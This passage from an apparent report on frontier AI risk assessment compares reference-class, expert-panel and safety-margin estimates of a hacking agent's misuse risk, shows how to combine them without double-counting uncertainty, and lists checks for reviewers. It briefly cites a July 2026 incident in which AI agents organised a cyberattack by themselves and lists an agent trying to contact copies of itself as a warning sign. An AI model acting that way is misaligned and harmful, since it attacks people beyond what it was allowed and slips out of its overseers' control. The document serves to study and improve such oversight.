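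With the wider range, the mean is higher than three-quarters of the values in the distribution. Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern in their human panel's estimates of how much AI would raise the risk of ransomware.

The verdict changes when the range reaches a factor of about 13. Shlyakhter's correction for physical measurements, the milder of the two tried earlier, would widen it to about 18 and raise the mean to 2.7%. Apart from novelty, the panel's range might also be too narrow because the errors in the attack's three steps could be correlated. If each step is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5 and the errors are independent, the whole attack is uncertain by a factor of 5. If the same unknown, such as how well the agent copes with unfamiliar networks, causes all three errors, the factor is about 16 and the mean is 2.4%.

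### The safety margin

The agent scores 48 out of 100 on a set of hacking tasks, and the developer requires stronger safeguards at 60. The developer could release the agent with its existing safeguards if it considered only the measured score. The assessor adds 10 points for ability that the tests failed to bring out and 8 points for six months of progress. The total is 66, so the developer has to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the agent.

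The allowance for under-tested ability has some support from real tests. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on simulated attacks and found that performance rose steadily each time the available computing power was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. If this agent gains 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, the 10-point allowance covers an attacker who spends 100 times as much on it as the testers did. An attacker could plausibly spend that much, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost only $168.

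Test designers sometimes limit a model's computation on purpose. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI tests that capped the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The researchers said that without the cap, the models would have succeeded too often for them to calculate reliably how long a task the models could handle. A cap can keep a test useful for comparing models, but the assessor then needs to raise it to judge what a determined attacker could do.

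The 8 points for progress are harder to support. When AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, announced the Zero Energy results, he wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." An allowance based on average progress would have been far too small for the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

The assessor needs both allowances to reach the threshold, since 10 points alone give 58 and 8 points alone give 56. Adding them is correct if they are the average amounts by which earlier tests and forecasts fell short. If instead the errors are independent and average zero, and each allowance is large enough 95% of the time, a joint 95% allowance is √(10² + 8²), or 12.8 points, which makes the total 60.8. Adding the two 95% allowances would give one that is large enough about 99% of the time. Cullen (1994) studied this effect in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk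 Assessment* by comparing how cautious the inputs are with how cautious the result is. The agent needs stronger safeguards in both cases, but in the second the total is less than a point over the threshold.

### The results side by side

| Approach | Main assumption | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class | The agent is like 40 earlier AI releases | 1.2% | Release |
| Reference class | The agent is like 12 kinds of self-spreading software | 19% | Do not release |
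| Expert panel | The panel's own range is wide enough | 1.0% | Release |
| Expert panel | The range should be a factor of 25 each way | 3.5% | Do not release |
| Safety margin | The test measured the agent's full ability, and it won't improve | 48, threshold 60 | Release with existing safeguards |
| Safety margin | The test missed 10 points, and progress will add 8 | 66, threshold 60 | Strengthen safeguards first |

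Every approach can produce either verdict. The reference-class verdict depends on what the assessor considers similar, the panel verdict on how far the assessor widens the range, and the margin verdict on the size of the allowances. A developer that wanted to release the agent could report 1.2%, 1.0% and a score of 48, and appear to have three independent reasons for confidence.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says that developers lack specific guidance on presenting risk estimates that are useful for decisions without hiding uncertainty or the many ways a harm could happen. Showing at least two versions of each result is a reasonable minimum. It takes only a few extra lines and lets readers see which assumption to question.

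Each approach also leaves out different factors. The reference classes contain no case involving the agent's new ability, and their base rates wouldn't change if the developer doubled its safeguards. The panel can assess both the ability and the safeguards, but it considers only attacks in which someone misuses the agent. It would miss an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents organised an attack by themselves. The test covers the agent's ability however it is used, but the score of 48 doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has.

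### Combining the results without counting the same uncertainty twice

Averaging all the percentages in the table would be a mistake, because some of them allow for the same uncertainty. The software class and the wider range both allow for the agent being unlike earlier AI models. The panel also knew the agent's test score when it estimated the steps, so it may already have allowed for weak testing. The assessor should decide where each uncertainty belongs and count it only there.

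| Uncertainty | Where the assessor counts it |
|---|---|
| Ability that the tests missed, and progress | The panel estimates the three steps again for an agent that scores 58 now and 66 in six months |
| The panel's doubts about the three steps | The panel's own range, a factor of 5 each way |
| A serious mistake in the three-step model, or a route nobody listed | A separate branch with a probability of 10% |
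| The risk if the three-step model is wrong | The average of the two reference classes, 10.2% |

Suppose the panel raises the three steps to 36%, 25% and 10% for the more capable agent. The median becomes 0.9%, and with the same factor of 5 the mean is about 1.45%. The total risk is then

0.9 × 1.45% + 0.1 × 10.2% = 2.3%.

If the assessor also widened the panel's range to a factor of 25 because the agent is new, the total would rise to about 5.4%. More than half of that total would come from counting novelty a second time. With a limit of 5%, this mistake alone would block the release. The assessor could legitimately widen the range to account for related errors in the three steps, because the separate branch doesn't cover that relationship.

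The choice of reference class still matters, but much less than before. The total would be 1.4% if the assessor used only the earlier AI releases for the branch, and 3.2% if they used only the self-spreading software. The original estimates, 1.2% and 19%, differed almost 16-fold. A dispute about the classes could still change the decision, because the total meets the 2% limit only if the software class gets less than about a third of the weight.

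The 10% probability for the branch is a guess, and 2.3% is too close to the limit to be the only basis for a decision. Murray and colleagues don't yet recommend using the exact numbers from their own models for decisions, and those models took much more work than this one. The safety margin is a sensible way to decide in such a case. Its allowances are also uncertain, but the developer can check them by repeating the test with more computing power, which isn't possible for the 10%. The score can inform the panel and also serve as a separate requirement, as long as the assessor doesn't raise the probability again because the agent failed the margin test.

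The developer therefore has to strengthen its safeguards and have the agent reassessed. Suppose the new safeguards halve the chance of the first step, from 36% to 18%. The panel's part of the estimate also halves, and the total falls to about 1.7%, which meets the limit. About 60% of the remaining risk then comes from the branch for unlisted routes, which safeguards against known kinds of misuse may not reduce. Further filters would lower the total only slightly, so the developer would do better to look for unexpected behaviour in contained tests or to limit what the agent can reach.

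### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether it came from a careful assessment or was chosen because it was convenient. These five checks address faults that could have changed the verdict on this agent.

1. **Did the assessor name the reference classes before looking up the base rates?** If the assessor had looked first, it would have been easy to report the 40 releases and drop the self-spreading software. The reviewer should ask for a dated list of the classes and for the rule that determined their members. For the software class, the rule has to explain why there are 12 kinds and not 125. The same principle applies to limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that developers define their risk tiers in advance under the EU Code, so that they can't adjust their tolerance shortly before a release.

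2. **Does a record of past errors justify the widening?** The assessor's factor of 25 is simply the panel's factor of 5 multiplied by itself. Nobody had checked how often the panel's earlier ranges were wrong, yet a factor of 12 would have left the mean below the limit and one of 14 would have put it above. If no such record exists, the assessment should show the mean for several factors. The margin's 10 and 8 points need the same support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* gave Google DeepMind only 10% for how often it tests its models, because its framework doesn't explain its safety buffer or what determines the frequency.

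3. **Does the assessment report shifts and widths separately?** The panel's mean rose from 1.0% to 3.5% because the assessor widened the range, and from 1.0% to 1.45% because the panel considered a more capable agent. A reader who sees only the means could take the larger increase for stronger evidence of danger, although no evidence lies behind it. The assessment should give the median, the range and the mean before and after each change. It should also show the score as 48 + 10 + 8, because a bare 66 looks like a measurement.

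4. **Would other reference classes, or slightly different records, change the verdict?** One incident among the 40 releases would have raised their estimate from 1.2% to 3.7%. The software class has the opposite problem. With only 12 members, the formula gives 3.8% even if none of them caused an incident, so the class could never have met a 2% limit. A reviewer should ask what record would have produced the other verdict. If no possible record could have, the class is too small to test the agent against that limit. The reviewer should also replace the classes in the combined estimate, which here moves the total between 1.4% and 3.2%.

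5. **Does the assessment state what would make the assessor revise it?** The limit covers a full year, but the agent, its users and companies' defences will change during that time. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Developers who sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to keeping their report on each model up to date, and specific conditions make that commitment easier to check. For this agent, they could include a score of 60 in any new test, twice as many customers as planned, a misuse case with losses above $50 million, or any attempt by the agent to contact other copies of itself. Some conditions should allow the estimate to fall.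 If a test with 100 times as much computing power raised the score by only 3 points, the allowance for missed ability would shrink from 10 points to 3. The total would then be 59, and the agent would no longer trigger the stronger safeguards.
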